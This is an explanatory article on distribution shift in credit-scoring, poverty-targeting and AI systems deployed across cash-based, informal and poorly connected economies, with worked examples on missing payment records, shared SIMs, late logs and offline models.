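# Distribution shift in AI deployed across urban, rural and cash-based economies

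## What changes when a model leaves the formal economy

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a person or place from existing records. A computer learns the rule from past examples, each pairing a set of inputs, X, with an outcome, Y. For a lender, X might be an applicant's age, salary deposits and account balance, and Y whether that person repaid. The lender enters a new applicant's X and gets an estimate of Y, usually a probability.

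The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely new applicants resemble the old ones. The training population is the people or places whose records went into the model, and the deployment population is the people or places the model is used on. Distribution shift is a difference between the two populations in P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of inputs X and outcome Y occurs.

Economic differences are one large source of distribution shift. Firms and governments train models on data from people with salaries, bank accounts and reliable internet connections, who leave long records. They then use those models to score loans, set charges, allocate aid or give advice in places where most work is informal, cash is common and connections are unreliable.

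Some of the mistakes a model makes outside the formal economy are not caused by distribution shift. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers in its training population and 16% in a new district. The shift accounts for at most the extra six percentage points, since the model would have made the other ten points of error anyway. Separating the two requires first measuring the error rate in the training population.

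### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is how often each outcome occurs among people with the same inputs. Three of the four kinds of shift are changes in one of these factors.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a lender might train its model on young shop assistants in the capital, then start lending in market towns, where more applicants are older and self-employed. If an older trader in a town repays as often as one with the same inputs in the capital, the relationship the lender wanted to capture still holds. But the capital's records may contain very few older traders, so the model's estimates for them would be based on little data.

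Under label shift, the outcome rate P(Y) changes, but the distribution of features given the outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. In an invented example, 10% of borrowers default in the training city and 30% default in a new district. In both places, 60% of defaulters buy airtime irregularly, compared with 20% of those who repay. Among 1,000 city borrowers, 60 irregular buyers default and 180 repay, so an irregular buyer's risk of default is 25%. Among 1,000 district borrowers, 180 irregular buyers default and 140 repay, so the risk is 56%. A model that still predicts 25% in the district understates the risk by more than half, although it ranks borrowers correctly because irregular buyers are more likely to default in both places.

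In the district, the same inputs went with different odds only because default was more common overall. That is not concept shift, which is a change in P(Y | X) that a new overall rate of the outcome cannot explain. For example, an aid agency might estimate poverty from roofs, livestock and furniture, and then a drought ruins the harvest. Families with good roofs now eat as little as families with bad ones used to. The roofs are the same, so P(X) may not have changed, and an agency that looked only at its inputs would miss the change in poverty.

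Let M mark which inputs are recorded and which are blank. Under missingness shift, P(M | X, Y) changes, while P(X, Y), the underlying behaviour and its results, may not. Suppose two traders each sell $400 of goods a month and are equally likely to repay a loan. The city trader's customers pay $300 of that by phone, and the village trader's customers pay $50. A lender that sees only phone payments will conclude that the village business is a sixth the size of the city one. The lender could easily mistake this gap for covariate shift (smaller businesses) or, once loans come due, for concept shift (tiny businesses that repay surprisingly well).

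These are idealised cases. A lender that moves from a capital city to farming districts will probably meet several of them at once.

### The systems

Credit scores built from phone records are the most commercial of these systems. They predict repayment from phone metadata (records of calls, texts, top-ups and locations, but not message content) and from transactions in mobile money, an account held with a phone company that uses agents to take in and pay out cash. *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), a survey by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, mapped 448 firms that score borrowers on this and related kinds of "alternative" data. Loans run from $10 or $20 in an emergency to $50,000 or more for a business.

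The label "AI credit scoring" covers a wide range of systems. In Uganda, the Grameen Foundation applies fixed rules to the ledgers of savings groups. Manda, in Argentina, uses language processing to categorize transactions and then applies fixed thresholds. Eshandi, in Zambia, automatically approves very small loans when a machine-learned score from mobile money data exceeds 0.9. IFC found that full automation like Eshandi's remains rare, that most of the mapped firms operate in Europe and North America, and that transaction data considered ordinary in one country is "alternative" in another.

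Governments and aid agencies more often rely on a proxy means test, a model that estimates a household's consumption from its housing, assets and members. Measuring consumption in detail is slow, so surveyors do it only for a sample of households. They also record easily checked facts about those homes, such as the type of roof, the number of rooms and whether there is a television. A statistician then fits a formula that estimates consumption from these facts. Officials can use the formula to score any applicant from the same short list of facts, and they set a cut-off score to decide who qualifies. The method suits places where few people have payslips, and Kenya's public health insurer uses it to set premiums for informal workers.

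Wealth maps estimate living standards for areas, usually villages or grid squares, from satellite images, phone metadata or both. They are cheaper and faster to produce than household surveys. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, put the price of an annual Demographic and Health Survey, a standard household survey, at $1.5 to 2 million for a single country, and official poverty statistics often come out months or years late. To make a map, researchers pair each surveyed village's measured wealth with satellite or phone data from the same place, then train a model on the pairs. Lights at night, building density, roads and calling patterns all carry some information about wealth. The trained model then estimates wealth in places no surveyor reached.

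For both the maps and the means tests, Y depends on how poverty is defined. Tan and colleagues explain that poverty can be defined by consumption, by what people are able to do, or by exclusion from social life, and that the choice affects who counts as poor. A map trained on household assets can therefore disagree with an aid programme that defines poverty by food consumption, even without distribution shift.

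General-purpose language and vision models are built for many tasks rather than one prediction. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, and vision models learn from images; many current systems handle both. A trader may ask one how to apply for a loan, and a farmer may send it a photograph of a sick plant. X is then the question or picture, and Y is the right answer for the person asking. The four kinds of shift still apply, but more loosely. A photograph of a handwritten ledger is covariate shift if the training images were mostly printed receipts. "How do I prove my income?" is closer to concept shift, since a payslip is the right answer for a clerk but not for a street vendor. Whoever offers such a model seldom has a file of past outcomes to check it against, as a lender does.

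### Informality, cash and connectivity in numbers

An estimated 57.9% of the world's employed people were in informal employment in 2025, hardly changed from 57.4% in 2015, according to International Labour Organization figures in the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The share ranges from 8.1% in Northern America and Europe to 87.6% in sub-Saharan Africa, and is 88.6% in the least developed countries.

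Informal employment means, roughly, a job without basic legal or social protection. Labour statisticians adopted a newer standard in 2023, which People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* summarises as work that labour law, taxation and social protection do not effectively cover, in law or in practice. A worker whose employer ignores the law therefore counts as informal too. Definitions have changed over time, and Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026), which republishes the ILO series, warns that older and newer data are not fully comparable. The series also excludes illegal activities.

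The main source of data on accounts and payments is the Global Findex, a World Bank survey. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) draws on interviews with nearly 150,000 adults and covers 2024. That year, 79% of adults worldwide, and 75% in low- and middle-income economies, had an account. The World Bank's *Digital technology is unlocking financial inclusion* counts adults as having an account if they have one at a bank or similar institution, with a mobile money provider, or both.

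Account ownership is a poor measure of how much of a person's money passes through the account. In low- and middle-income economies, 61% of adults made or received at least one digital payment, a figure that counts anyone who paid a single bill by phone and did everything else in cash. According to the reading of the same survey at FinDev Gateway (2025), a website on financial inclusion, about 55% of private-sector wage earners still receive their wages in cash, though one might expect wages to go digital first.

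Most people who do not use mobile internet live within reach of it. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, calls people outside the reach of mobile broadband the coverage gap and people within reach who do not use mobile internet the usage gap. At the end of 2025, 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device and about 3.4 billion did not, of whom 3.1 billion lived within coverage (GSMA, 2026). In Africa, networks reach 92% of the population, and 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026).

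GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) counts people as connected only if they use mobile internet on their own device. By that definition, 58% of people were connected at the end of 2024, 38% were in the usage gap and 4% were in the coverage gap. Another 710 million people went online that year on someone else's phone or a shared one. Because the three shares add up to 100%, most of these people must be in the usage gap. They are online some of the time, but the records are in another person's name.

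### Three divisions that overlap only partly

Urban or rural, formal or informal, and cash or digital are separate divisions, and a person can fall on either side of each. The figures don't support a single split between a salaried, banked, connected city and a poor, cash-based countryside.

Agriculture accounts for only about a third of informal jobs worldwide, according to an ILO analysis reported by People Matters. Much of the rest is in trade, manufacturing and construction. Some informal jobs are in registered companies and even in government. In Timor-Leste and Cambodia, more than half of public-sector jobs are informal. A woman who sells clothes in the centre of a capital city may have excellent mobile reception but no contract or tax record, and may take payment in cash. Her neighbour who works in a factory may also be paid in cash.

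Many farmers in sub-Saharan Africa have digital accounts but don't receive their farm income through them. *Agriculture's cash problem has a digital solution* (Klapper and Tellez-Merchan, 2026) uses Findex data to show that 57% of people in the region who sell crops or livestock have an account, and 40% have mobile money. They pay bills and merchants digitally at about the same rate as their neighbours who don't farm, but only 25% receive the money for their produce into an account. A farmer may therefore use mobile money every day while the harvest, most of the year's income, never appears in the account's records.

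Comparing "urban" with "rural" results is therefore too coarse a test of a model. A model may do well on rural mobile money users and badly on urban cash traders, and its urban and rural averages could still be equal.

### The order of work

People who deploy or audit these systems can save a lot of effort by first checking what payment and phone records leave out, because gaps in the records will look like changes in behaviour in every later test. The second step is to check whether the model can run and keep a usable log where connections fail. The third is to test the model in the places where it will be used. Language and vision models need separate tests because they perform many tasks and rarely come with a record of outcomes.

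If accuracy drops in those tests, the auditor has to find out which kind of shift is responsible, because the remedies differ. Reweighting old examples can help with covariate shift but not with the changes a drought brings. Often no local outcomes exist yet, so the operator must decide whether and how to launch without them, then collect local data and retrain. The operator should use predictions to set charges and cut-offs only after that, once it knows how uncertain they are. Before any large commitment, it should also compare the model with simpler rules, because a short list of criteria may do nearly as well at a fraction of the cost. Monitoring should continue for as long as the model is in use, since prices, phone habits and livelihoods keep changing.

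## Checking what payment and phone records leave out

Every input to a credit or poverty model comes from a recorded event. The figure for money received comes from customers paying by phone, and the figure for usual location comes from a phone connecting to a mast. An auditor's first task is to list, for each input, which event generates the record and which people never generate one.

People who never create a record are harder to identify because they aren't in the data. A grocer may have no digital receipts because her customers pay in coins, because they pay into her son's account, or because she has gone out of business. A lender that looks only at her account can't tell which explanation is correct.

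Cash transactions don't appear in payment or phone records. Shared phones, extra SIM cards and resold phone numbers lead to records that are linked to the wrong person or cover only part of the right person's finances.

### Two traders with the same turnover

Suppose a city hairdresser and a village grocer each turn over 100,000 shillings a month. The hairdresser takes 80% of it in digital payments and the grocer takes 20%. The lender built its model on people like the hairdresser, so the model estimates turnover by dividing digital receipts by 0.8:

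- Hairdresser: 80,000 ÷ 0.8 = 100,000
- Grocer: 20,000 ÷ 0.8 = 25,000

The estimate is correct for the hairdresser but only a quarter of the true figure for the grocer. A year later, more of the grocer's customers pay by phone, which raises her digital share to 40%. Her sales haven't changed, but her estimated income has doubled to 40,000 ÷ 0.8 = 50,000.

In general, the estimate is T · s / 0.8, where T is true turnover and s is the digital share. A change in how customers pay therefore affects the estimate in the same way as a change in how much they buy, and the two changes can move it in opposite directions. If the grocer's sales had fallen by 30% that year, the estimate would still have risen from 25,000 to 35,000.

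Few lenders write such a division down, but a model trained on repayment can do much the same thing. If past borrowers with 20,000 in digital receipts mostly ran tiny businesses, the model will score the grocer as if her business were tiny too. This is missingness shift, since she and the hairdresser differ only in how much of their trade is recorded.

Replacing 0.8 with a local average only partly helps. If digital shares in the grocer's market average 30% and range from 20% to 40%, dividing by 0.3 still makes the estimates for some traders a third too low and for others a third too high. The lender also cannot work out a trader's digital share from her account. If the grocer spends her cash takings on stock without depositing them, every payment in the account is digital, and she appears to take no cash.

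The hairdresser's figures are realistic for Nairobi. FSD Kenya's *Cashlite has arrived in Kenya. It just took a while* (2025) draws on financial diaries, which track a household's income and spending in detail. One diarist, a motorcycle-taxi rider called "Brian", takes an average of 1,145 shillings a day through M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile money service, and 284 in cash, so 80% of his takings are digital. Kenyans have moved away from cash quickly. In diaries from 2012–13, cash accounted for 96% of spending payments. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of M-Pesa users who used it every day rose from 23.6% to 52.5%. A lender still using a 2021 model in 2024 could easily have mistaken this rise in M-Pesa use for a boom in small trade.

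Even a payment that reaches the record is easy to misread. Brian's customers mostly pay him through Send Money, the M-Pesa function for transfers between individuals. He has a merchant till but has only put a 10-shilling test payment through it, so a lender that counts till receipts as business income would conclude that he has no business. Another diarist saved 500 shillings for an electric kettle by sending a friend 100 shillings at a time and taking cash in return, which spared her the withdrawal fee. Her account shows five payments to a friend, which a lender would probably mistake for spending.

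Counting every incoming transfer as business income causes the opposite error. In 2025, tax officials in the Indian state of Karnataka sent notices to traders who had received more than 4 million rupees through UPI, India's instant payment system. The officials treated all UPI inflows as turnover, according to Outlook Business' *‘No UPI, Only Cash’*. The Week's *GST notice row Won't pursue cases 2-3 years old assures CM* (2025) reported traders' complaints that many of the notices counted loans and personal transactions. Some vendors responded by refusing UPI, so an estimate based on digital receipts would have shown their sales collapsing.

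### Whether cash users are worse borrowers

Many traders stay in cash for reasons unrelated to whether they repay. CGAP's *Why Merchants Still Choose Cash in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that merchant fees typically run from 0.5% to 3% of each digital sale. At 3%, a trader who makes $1 profit on a $10 sale loses 30 cents of it. Many suppliers insist on cash or a personal transfer, so a trader who takes merchant payments may have to pay another fee to get the money out. Traders also fear that digital records will lead to inaccurate tax demands, a fear that seems reasonable given the Karnataka notices.

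Even so, there is good evidence from India that firms that use less cash repay more often. *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* (Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng, 2026) studies Indifi, an online lender that makes unsecured loans to small businesses. In an earlier draft (Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng, 2021), the data cover 71,293 applications made between 2015 and 2019. Every applicant had to supply six months of bank statements, which together contained more than 35 million transactions.

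Ghosh and colleagues used the text label on each transaction to sort payments into cash (deposits and withdrawals) and cashless. The cashless share of each firm's payments averaged 72% by value. To isolate the effect of that share, they compared firms in the same industry and postcode area with similar revenue and credit scores.

A firm whose cashless share was one standard deviation higher (about 22 percentage points in the 2021 draft) was 2 percentage points more likely to get a loan, an increase of 10% over the baseline rate. If approved, the firm paid half a percentage point less interest and got a loan 14% larger. It was also 2 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 13%.

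How a firm made payments was a better guide than how it received them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an owner who makes all payments traceably cannot easily divert the firm's money to personal spending. Customers largely decide how they pay the firm.

Payment types that identify the other party, such as internet bank transfers and certified cheques, were also more predictive. Indian mobile apps often combined a day's payments or showed an ID instead of a name. In the 2021 draft, firms that used more of these less detailed payments in place of cash were slightly less likely to get a loan. This is a problem for scoring market traders from their phones, since mobile payments are often their only digital payments.

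There are two main explanations for the link between cashless payment and repayment. Payment records may help the lender choose better borrowers, and better borrowers may choose cashless payment because they have less to hide. Ghosh and colleagues think both are true. They call payment records "digital collateral" because sharing them hurts a bad borrower more than a good one. They also find that a fuller record makes other signals, such as a credit score, more informative.

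Some of the evidence for the information explanation comes from the Indian government's withdrawal of large banknotes in November 2016, which left cash short for months. The shortage was milder at the 3,000 or so bank branches that store new notes for the central bank, and most of the borrowers Ghosh and colleagues spoke to did not know whether they banked at one. Firms that banked at these branches used slightly more cash afterwards. In their 2021 draft, Ghosh and colleagues use that difference to estimate that cashless payment raises a firm's chance of approval by roughly ten times as much as the ordinary comparison suggests, though they warn against taking the size literally.

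This is evidence that the lender reacts to payment records. It doesn't show that a firm repays better once it goes cashless, because the test covers approvals and not defaults. A study of Alipay, a Chinese payment app, has the same limitation. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, shared bicycles encouraged people to start paying by phone in shops, and paying that way raised their probability of getting credit by roughly 56%.

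Which explanation is right matters most where a whole region still uses cash. If cashless payments help because they give lenders information, cash traders in a farming district are harder to judge but no worse as borrowers than anyone else. The lender should treat a sparse payment record as a reason for more uncertainty, and perhaps a smaller first loan, but not as a bad sign. It can also look for other evidence, such as a supplier's order book.

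If the cashless share of a trader's sales predicts repayment because better borrowers choose cashless payment, it is informative only where traders have that choice. In a district where customers carry only cash and suppliers insist on it, honest and dishonest traders alike will have a low cashless share. The same share then implies different odds of repayment than it did among Indifi's applicants, which is concept shift. A model trained on those applicants would give lower scores to traders throughout the district.

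The two explanations also lead to different forecasts for a district that is moving to phone payments. If payment records reveal who is a good borrower, moving traders onto phone payments will let lenders identify the good borrowers among them. If good borrowers are simply more likely to choose phone payments, a fee cut that draws everyone in will weaken the signal, because traders with something to hide will also be paying by phone.

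Neither explanation justifies using the Indian estimates to compare regions. Ghosh and colleagues compared firms within the same postcode area, so their result concerns neighbouring businesses in the same trade. It doesn't show that a district with a 20% cashless share has worse borrowers than a city with 80%. All their applicants also had bank accounts and had applied online. Before a model uses cashless share to compare districts, the lender should check that the share predicts repayment within each one.

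### Whose phone and whose number

Phone records are also tied to a number or a handset, and only indirectly to a person. In low- and middle-income economies, 84% of adults own a mobile phone, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?* Women are 9 percentage points less likely than men to own one, and adults in the poorest 40% of households are 8 points less likely than richer adults. Among owners, 23% have a SIM card registered in someone else's name, as LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025* reports from the same survey. That leaves about 65% of adults (0.84 × 0.77) with a phone registered to them. In Tanzania and Nepal, more than 40% of phone owners have no SIM in their own name, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *World Bank claims 23% mobile phones have SIM cards with wrong identities*.

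*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes how lenders in Nairobi deal with such records. Mwesigwa lived in the city between February and November 2025 and followed four startups, identified by pseudonyms, that build credit-scoring systems. He also attended 11 industry events and conducted 32 interviews with 30 people, including data scientists, bankers and policy staff. The study is good evidence of what these firms do, but it doesn't measure how often their records are wrong.

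Safaricom, the phone company behind M-Pesa, holds the most complete payment records in Kenya, and rival lenders have little access to them. The startups rebuild the records from text messages instead. M-Pesa texts its users after every transaction, and banks send similar alerts. A borrower installs a loan app and lets it read their messages. Software then picks out the amounts, times and names, sorts the payments into categories and assembles something like a bank statement. One startup boss said a full customer report takes 20 minutes.

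The categories depend on people who know the place. One Kenyan team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley startup and added "sports betting" and "food" to the client's list. A data scientist at Moonshot, the largest of the four startups, spent four hours reading transaction messages to work out how people earned and spent. A model trained on another country's messages would need this work done again.

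A rebuilt statement can have gaps that a real one would not. A bank's product lead admitted to Mwesigwa and colleagues that the results are not fully accurate. If a borrower has deleted old messages or recently bought a new handset, the history may cover only the past week. People with basic phones can't install the app, and only 33% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone, according to the World Bank. Even a complete statement might not predict repayment, as Moonshot discovered with its first loans.

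When several people share a phone, a lender may treat their records as one person's, or treat the sharing itself as a sign of fraud. Moonshot gives every handset an ID and checks whether other people have used it to borrow. Its data scientist gave the example of a handset with 20 loan applications in ten days from four phone numbers. That is worth investigating, since borrowers do sometimes try to trick the system. But a rule that counts only the numbers used on a handset would also flag two sisters who share a phone. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poorer people in cities, who are the customers these firms say they want to include.

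People with several SIM cards have the opposite problem, because each number carries only part of their activity. Suppose the village grocer, who now makes 40% of her sales digitally, takes 60% of those payments on one SIM and the rest on another. A lender that knows only about the first SIM sees 100,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24,000 shillings a month. Dividing by 0.8 gives an estimated turnover of 30,000, so missing the second SIM removes most of the apparent gain from her customers' switch to phone payments.

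When a phone number is resold, its records mix the histories of different people. Phone companies reissue a number after a period of inactivity, but lenders often keep using it to identify the borrower. An engineer who had worked at a large phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that this goes wrong when a number has had "6-7 identities", most of them with digital loans. He was giving an illustration, and the study did not measure how common such numbers are. Someone who buys a SIM that once belonged to a defaulter can inherit the debt, and even a blacklisting at the credit bureau.

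### Migrant workers in India

India's interstate migrants, who number more than 54 million, face many of these problems at once. The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research organisation, reviewed documents and interviewed people across India's digital finance industry. It found that most digital lenders focus on young, employed city-dwellers. Its report illustrates the consequences with "Mohan", a composite character who has worked in a garment factory in Surat for four years while his family lives in a village in Odisha. One lender after another rejects him, although he has a steady, full-time job.

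Some migrants use different phones and numbers at home and at work, so they miss the one-time passwords that lenders send to confirm identity. An applicant may also fail a lender's checks because the nearest phone mast is far from where he registered his SIM. Lenders defend this rule by saying that such a person may be hard to reach, which is a fair concern about someone who has disappeared but not about someone who makes the same journey twice a year.

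Migrant workers' income is also hard to judge from payment records. Some contractors pay in advance, and others pay weekly or monthly. Some deduct living costs before paying, so the deposits understate what the worker earns. Many migrants ask a shopkeeper to make digital payments for them, which may not appear under the migrant's name. The Center for Financial Inclusion describes how these exclusions happen but gives no rejection rates, so it is unclear how many viable borrowers lenders lose this way.

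A lender could use the same facts to assess a borrower. India Migration Now, an organisation that studies migrants' data trails, planned a loan product that would score migrants partly on how often they travel, how long they stay and how regularly they send money home. Under such a score, two phone locations a year could be a sign of stability for a worker like Mohan.

### A checklist for each input

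Most of these checks require questioning a fairly small number of people. If digital shares vary as much as they did among Indifi's applicants, a random sample of 100 traders will usually estimate the local average to within about 4 percentage points. The auditor should also check that the data file distinguishes a true zero from a blank, since a blank can mean cash, another SIM or a failed connection.

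| Input | Event that creates the record | What it misses or mixes in | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | Someone pays into this account | Misses cash sales and payments to a relative's number; mixes in loans and gifts | Ask a sample of traders for a full week's takings, including cash |
| Money spent | The account holder sends money | Misses cash spending and payments through a shopkeeper; mixes in disguised withdrawals | Ask what a sample of transfers to individuals were for |
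| Cashless share | A payment, deposit or withdrawal passes through the account | Misses cash that a trader spends without depositing | Compare with surveyed shares; test whether it predicts repayment within each district |
| Text-message history | An alert reaches a smartphone with the app | Misses basic phones, deleted messages and old handsets | Record the date of the earliest message and any long gaps |
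| Calls and airtime | Someone uses or tops up this SIM | Misses other SIMs; mixes in other users of the phone | Ask how many SIMs the person has and who else uses the phone |
| Location | The phone connects to a mast | Misses trips without the phone; mixes in other users' trips | Check how many seasonal migrants a mismatch rule would reject |
| Loans linked to a number | Any holder of the number borrows | Misses loans under the person's old numbers; mixes in previous holders' loans | Start the history on the date the current holder got the number |
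| Applications per handset | Anyone applies from the phone | Mixes families and neighbours with fraudsters | Have a person review flagged cases before rejecting them |

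## Running and logging models where connections fail

A phone with no signal can also leave a gap in a trader's record. Patchy connections cause three problems. First, some inputs go missing or arrive damaged, so the model works from an incomplete record. Second, even when the inputs are fine, sometimes nobody can reach the model when a decision is due. Third, the logs that an operator later uses to judge the model include too few people with bad connections, because their records arrive late or never.

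Suppose a lender's model runs on a server and wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers in both the city and the village. City applicants fail to reach the server 5% of the time and villagers 40%, and the app turns away anyone it can't score. The lender then loses 14.5% of good borrowers in the city (5% plus a tenth of the other 95%) and 46% in the village (40% plus a tenth of the other 60%). Retraining won't close that gap, because the model is equally accurate in both places. The server's log won't show the gap either, because it has no entries for applications that never arrived.

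Google encountered both damaged inputs and an unreachable model in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the study. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

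The system also had to upload each photograph to a server. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours because the internet was slow.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study within Thailand's national screening programme, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. It reports that 31.5% of patients were referred, but that figure combines referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight. Better diagnosis would not have prevented referrals for the last two reasons. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains that Google later changed its procedure so that a specialist reviewed unreadable images before the clinic referred anyone elsewhere.

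### When a missing report counts as zero

Software often records missing data as zero. Suppose an app tells a lender each week whether a trader made any sales. In both a city and a village, 800 of 1,000 traders are selling. Of those who are selling, 90% will repay a loan, compared with 50% of the rest. The app fails to deliver 5% of reports in the city and 40% in the village, and the lender's software records each missing report as zero sales.

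| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Traders with no sales | 200 | 200 |
| Traders with sales whose report went missing | 40 | 320 |
| Total entered as zero | 240 | 520 |
| Of these, number who repay | 136 (57%) | 388 (75%) |

A model trained in the city will treat a zero as a sign of inactivity and predict a 57% chance of repayment. In the village the true chance is 75%, although traders in the two places behave identically. If the lender requires 70%, it will reject all 520 villagers with a zero, including 288 who were selling and would have repaid.

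Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) describe the general problem in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They encountered it at an American healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against Covid-19. The true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%, according to public health data. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider recording it. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would have raised the recorded rate without changing anyone's health.

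The recorded inputs are X̃ = X ⊙ ξ, where X is the list of true inputs, ξ is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero in ξ sets the matching input to zero. Each input has a missingness rate, written mˢ in the training population and mᵗ in the deployment population. The correction assumes that P(X, Y) is the same in both populations and that values go missing at random, with a probability that depends only on the missingness rate.

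If the records show which values are missing, the problem reduces to covariate shift, so the best prediction for any record is the same in both places. A lender that labelled missing reports "unknown" would find that 90% of known sellers, 50% of known non-sellers and 82% of unknowns repay in both the city and the village. Zhou and colleagues prove that without such labels, the best linear model from the training population can do arbitrarily worse in the deployment population than guessing the average outcome for everyone.

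The records alone don't reveal how much is missing. An input that appears in 25% of records might be truly present in 25% of cases, or present in 50% with half of them lost. But the ratio between the two populations is recoverable, because every nonzero value in the records is real:

(1 − mᵗ) / (1 − mˢ) = share of nonzero values in deployment / share of nonzero values in training

In the example, the lender has sales reports from 480 villagers and 760 city traders, and 480 ÷ 760 = 0.632. This equals the ratio of the true delivery rates, 0.6 ÷ 0.95, so the lender doesn't need to know the rates themselves. It can now make the city data as patchy as the village data by setting a random 36.8% of the city's sales reports to zero. This gives 280 more traders a zero, and 252 of them repay. The city data now have 520 traders with a zero, of whom 388 repay, so a model retrained on these data will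 predict a 75% chance of repayment for a trader with a zero.

This blanking method works only if the deployment population has at least as much missing for every input, since it can't restore lost values. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues also give a formula that works in either direction:

βᵗ = E[X̃ᵗᵀ X̃ᵗ]⁻¹ ((1 − r) ⊙ E[X̃ˢᵀ Yˢ])

Here 1 − r is the ratio above for each input, and βᵗ is the corrected set of coefficients. The first factor describes how recorded inputs vary together in the deployment population, which requires no local outcomes. The second takes each input's link to the outcome in the training data and scales it by the ratio. (The paper prints r where 1 − r must be meant. If nothing had changed, r would be zero and so would every coefficient.)

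The correction worked very well on artificial data. In a test with two interchangeable inputs, it cut a linear model's squared error from 1.26 times the variance of the outcome to 0.19 times, almost as good as training on deployment outcomes. Guessing the average would score 1 on this scale. The gains were smaller with real inputs and invented outcomes. On a bank's customer data, the error fell from 0.371 to 0.339 when the deployment data had more gaps.

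The formula failed on real data when Zhou and colleagues tried to move a model that predicted death within 48 hours from one hospital to another. The uncorrected model ranked a patient who died above one who survived 59% of the time. That fell to 54% with the formula and 56% with blanking. The hospitals probably had different kinds of patients, and doctors may decide whether to order a test by looking at the patient, which would make the gaps in the data non-random.

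Gaps in village data may not be random either, since a storm can knock out a phone mast and keep customers at home. A real difference in behaviour can also easily make the correction wrong. Suppose the village's connection is as good as the city's, but only about 505 of its traders are selling. The lender again receives 480 sales reports, so the correction again puts the repayment rate among zeros at 75%. The true rate is 52%, so the lender would approve many bad loans.

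Marking gaps at the source is therefore much better than correcting for them later. The app can number its short weekly reports and send one even when there are no sales. If report 14 arrives right after report 12, the lender knows that report 13 is missing and can record that week's sales as unknown.

### Records that arrive late

Suppose an urban and a rural area each make 1,000 transactions a day. By midnight, 95% of the urban records and 60% of the rural ones have reached the server. The dashboard shows a rural share of 600 ÷ 1,550 = 39%, although the true share is 50%. An analyst might conclude that rural trade has fallen. The analyst can avoid this mistake by waiting a fixed period, perhaps a week, before comparing each day's records, so that nearly all of them have arrived from both areas.

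Each record needs a phone timestamp for when the transaction happened and a server timestamp for when the record arrived. The analyst can then measure how long the slowest area takes to deliver, say, 99% of its records, and wait that long before analyzing the data. Real problems go unnoticed during that wait.

The rural share at midnight was 39% tonight, as on earlier nights, but a drop in that share could come from either a fall in rural trade or a network fault. If rural trade falls by half, 300 rural records arrive by midnight and the share drops to 300 ÷ 1,250 = 24%. The share also drops to 24% if trade is steady and a network fault lets only 30% of rural records through. A drop at midnight is therefore a good reason to check the network, but a drift alarm should wait for the full count, which would show whether trade had fallen.

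Late records can also damage a model before launch, because engineers usually train on an archive in which those records have already arrived. If a rural trader made ten sales the day before she applied for a loan, the archive contains all ten, but perhaps only six had arrived by the night she applied. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by building each training example only from records that had arrived when the decision was due.

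Some records never reach the log. An analyst who knows that 60% of rural decisions were logged can weight each logged decision by 1 ÷ 0.6, which restores the rural area's share of the data. This assumes that the lost decisions were like the logged ones, but the most remote users may have both the worst connections and the least accurate predictions. It is safer for the phone to store every attempt, including failures, and send the records when it reconnects.

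### What happens when nobody can reach the model

An operator has four main ways to handle a decision that comes due offline, and most systems will need a mixture.

| Option | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device | Capable phones, and updates to every copy | Some groups lose more accuracy than others; old versions stay in use |
| Queue that sends later | Delay | The facts have changed by the time the answer comes, or two offline branches lend the same money |
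| Simple fallback rule | Less accurate than the model | A harsh default becomes the normal treatment for people with bad connections |
| Human decision | Staff time and training | Staff differ in their judgement, and their decisions may never reach the log |

A credit score or a proxy means test can be a short sum that would run on almost any smartphone. Language models need far more memory. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) tested an offline maternal-health assistant, built for conditions in Nigeria, on a phone with 6 GB of memory. The assistant took a median of 14.3 seconds to answer and sent its stored records once the phone reconnected. Clinicians accepted 147 of 150 answers. A smaller model was faster but lost track of the conversation more often. In-house doctors wrote the questions, so the result may not hold for questions that mothers type themselves.

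*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren compared two models of the same size and chose the one that kept closer to its sources, because the more helpful one made dangerous errors. On an open-ended health test, a model too large for a phone scored about five times as high. An operator who gives connected users the large model and everyone else the small one will therefore create a gap in quality even without distribution shift. A planned field test did not take place.

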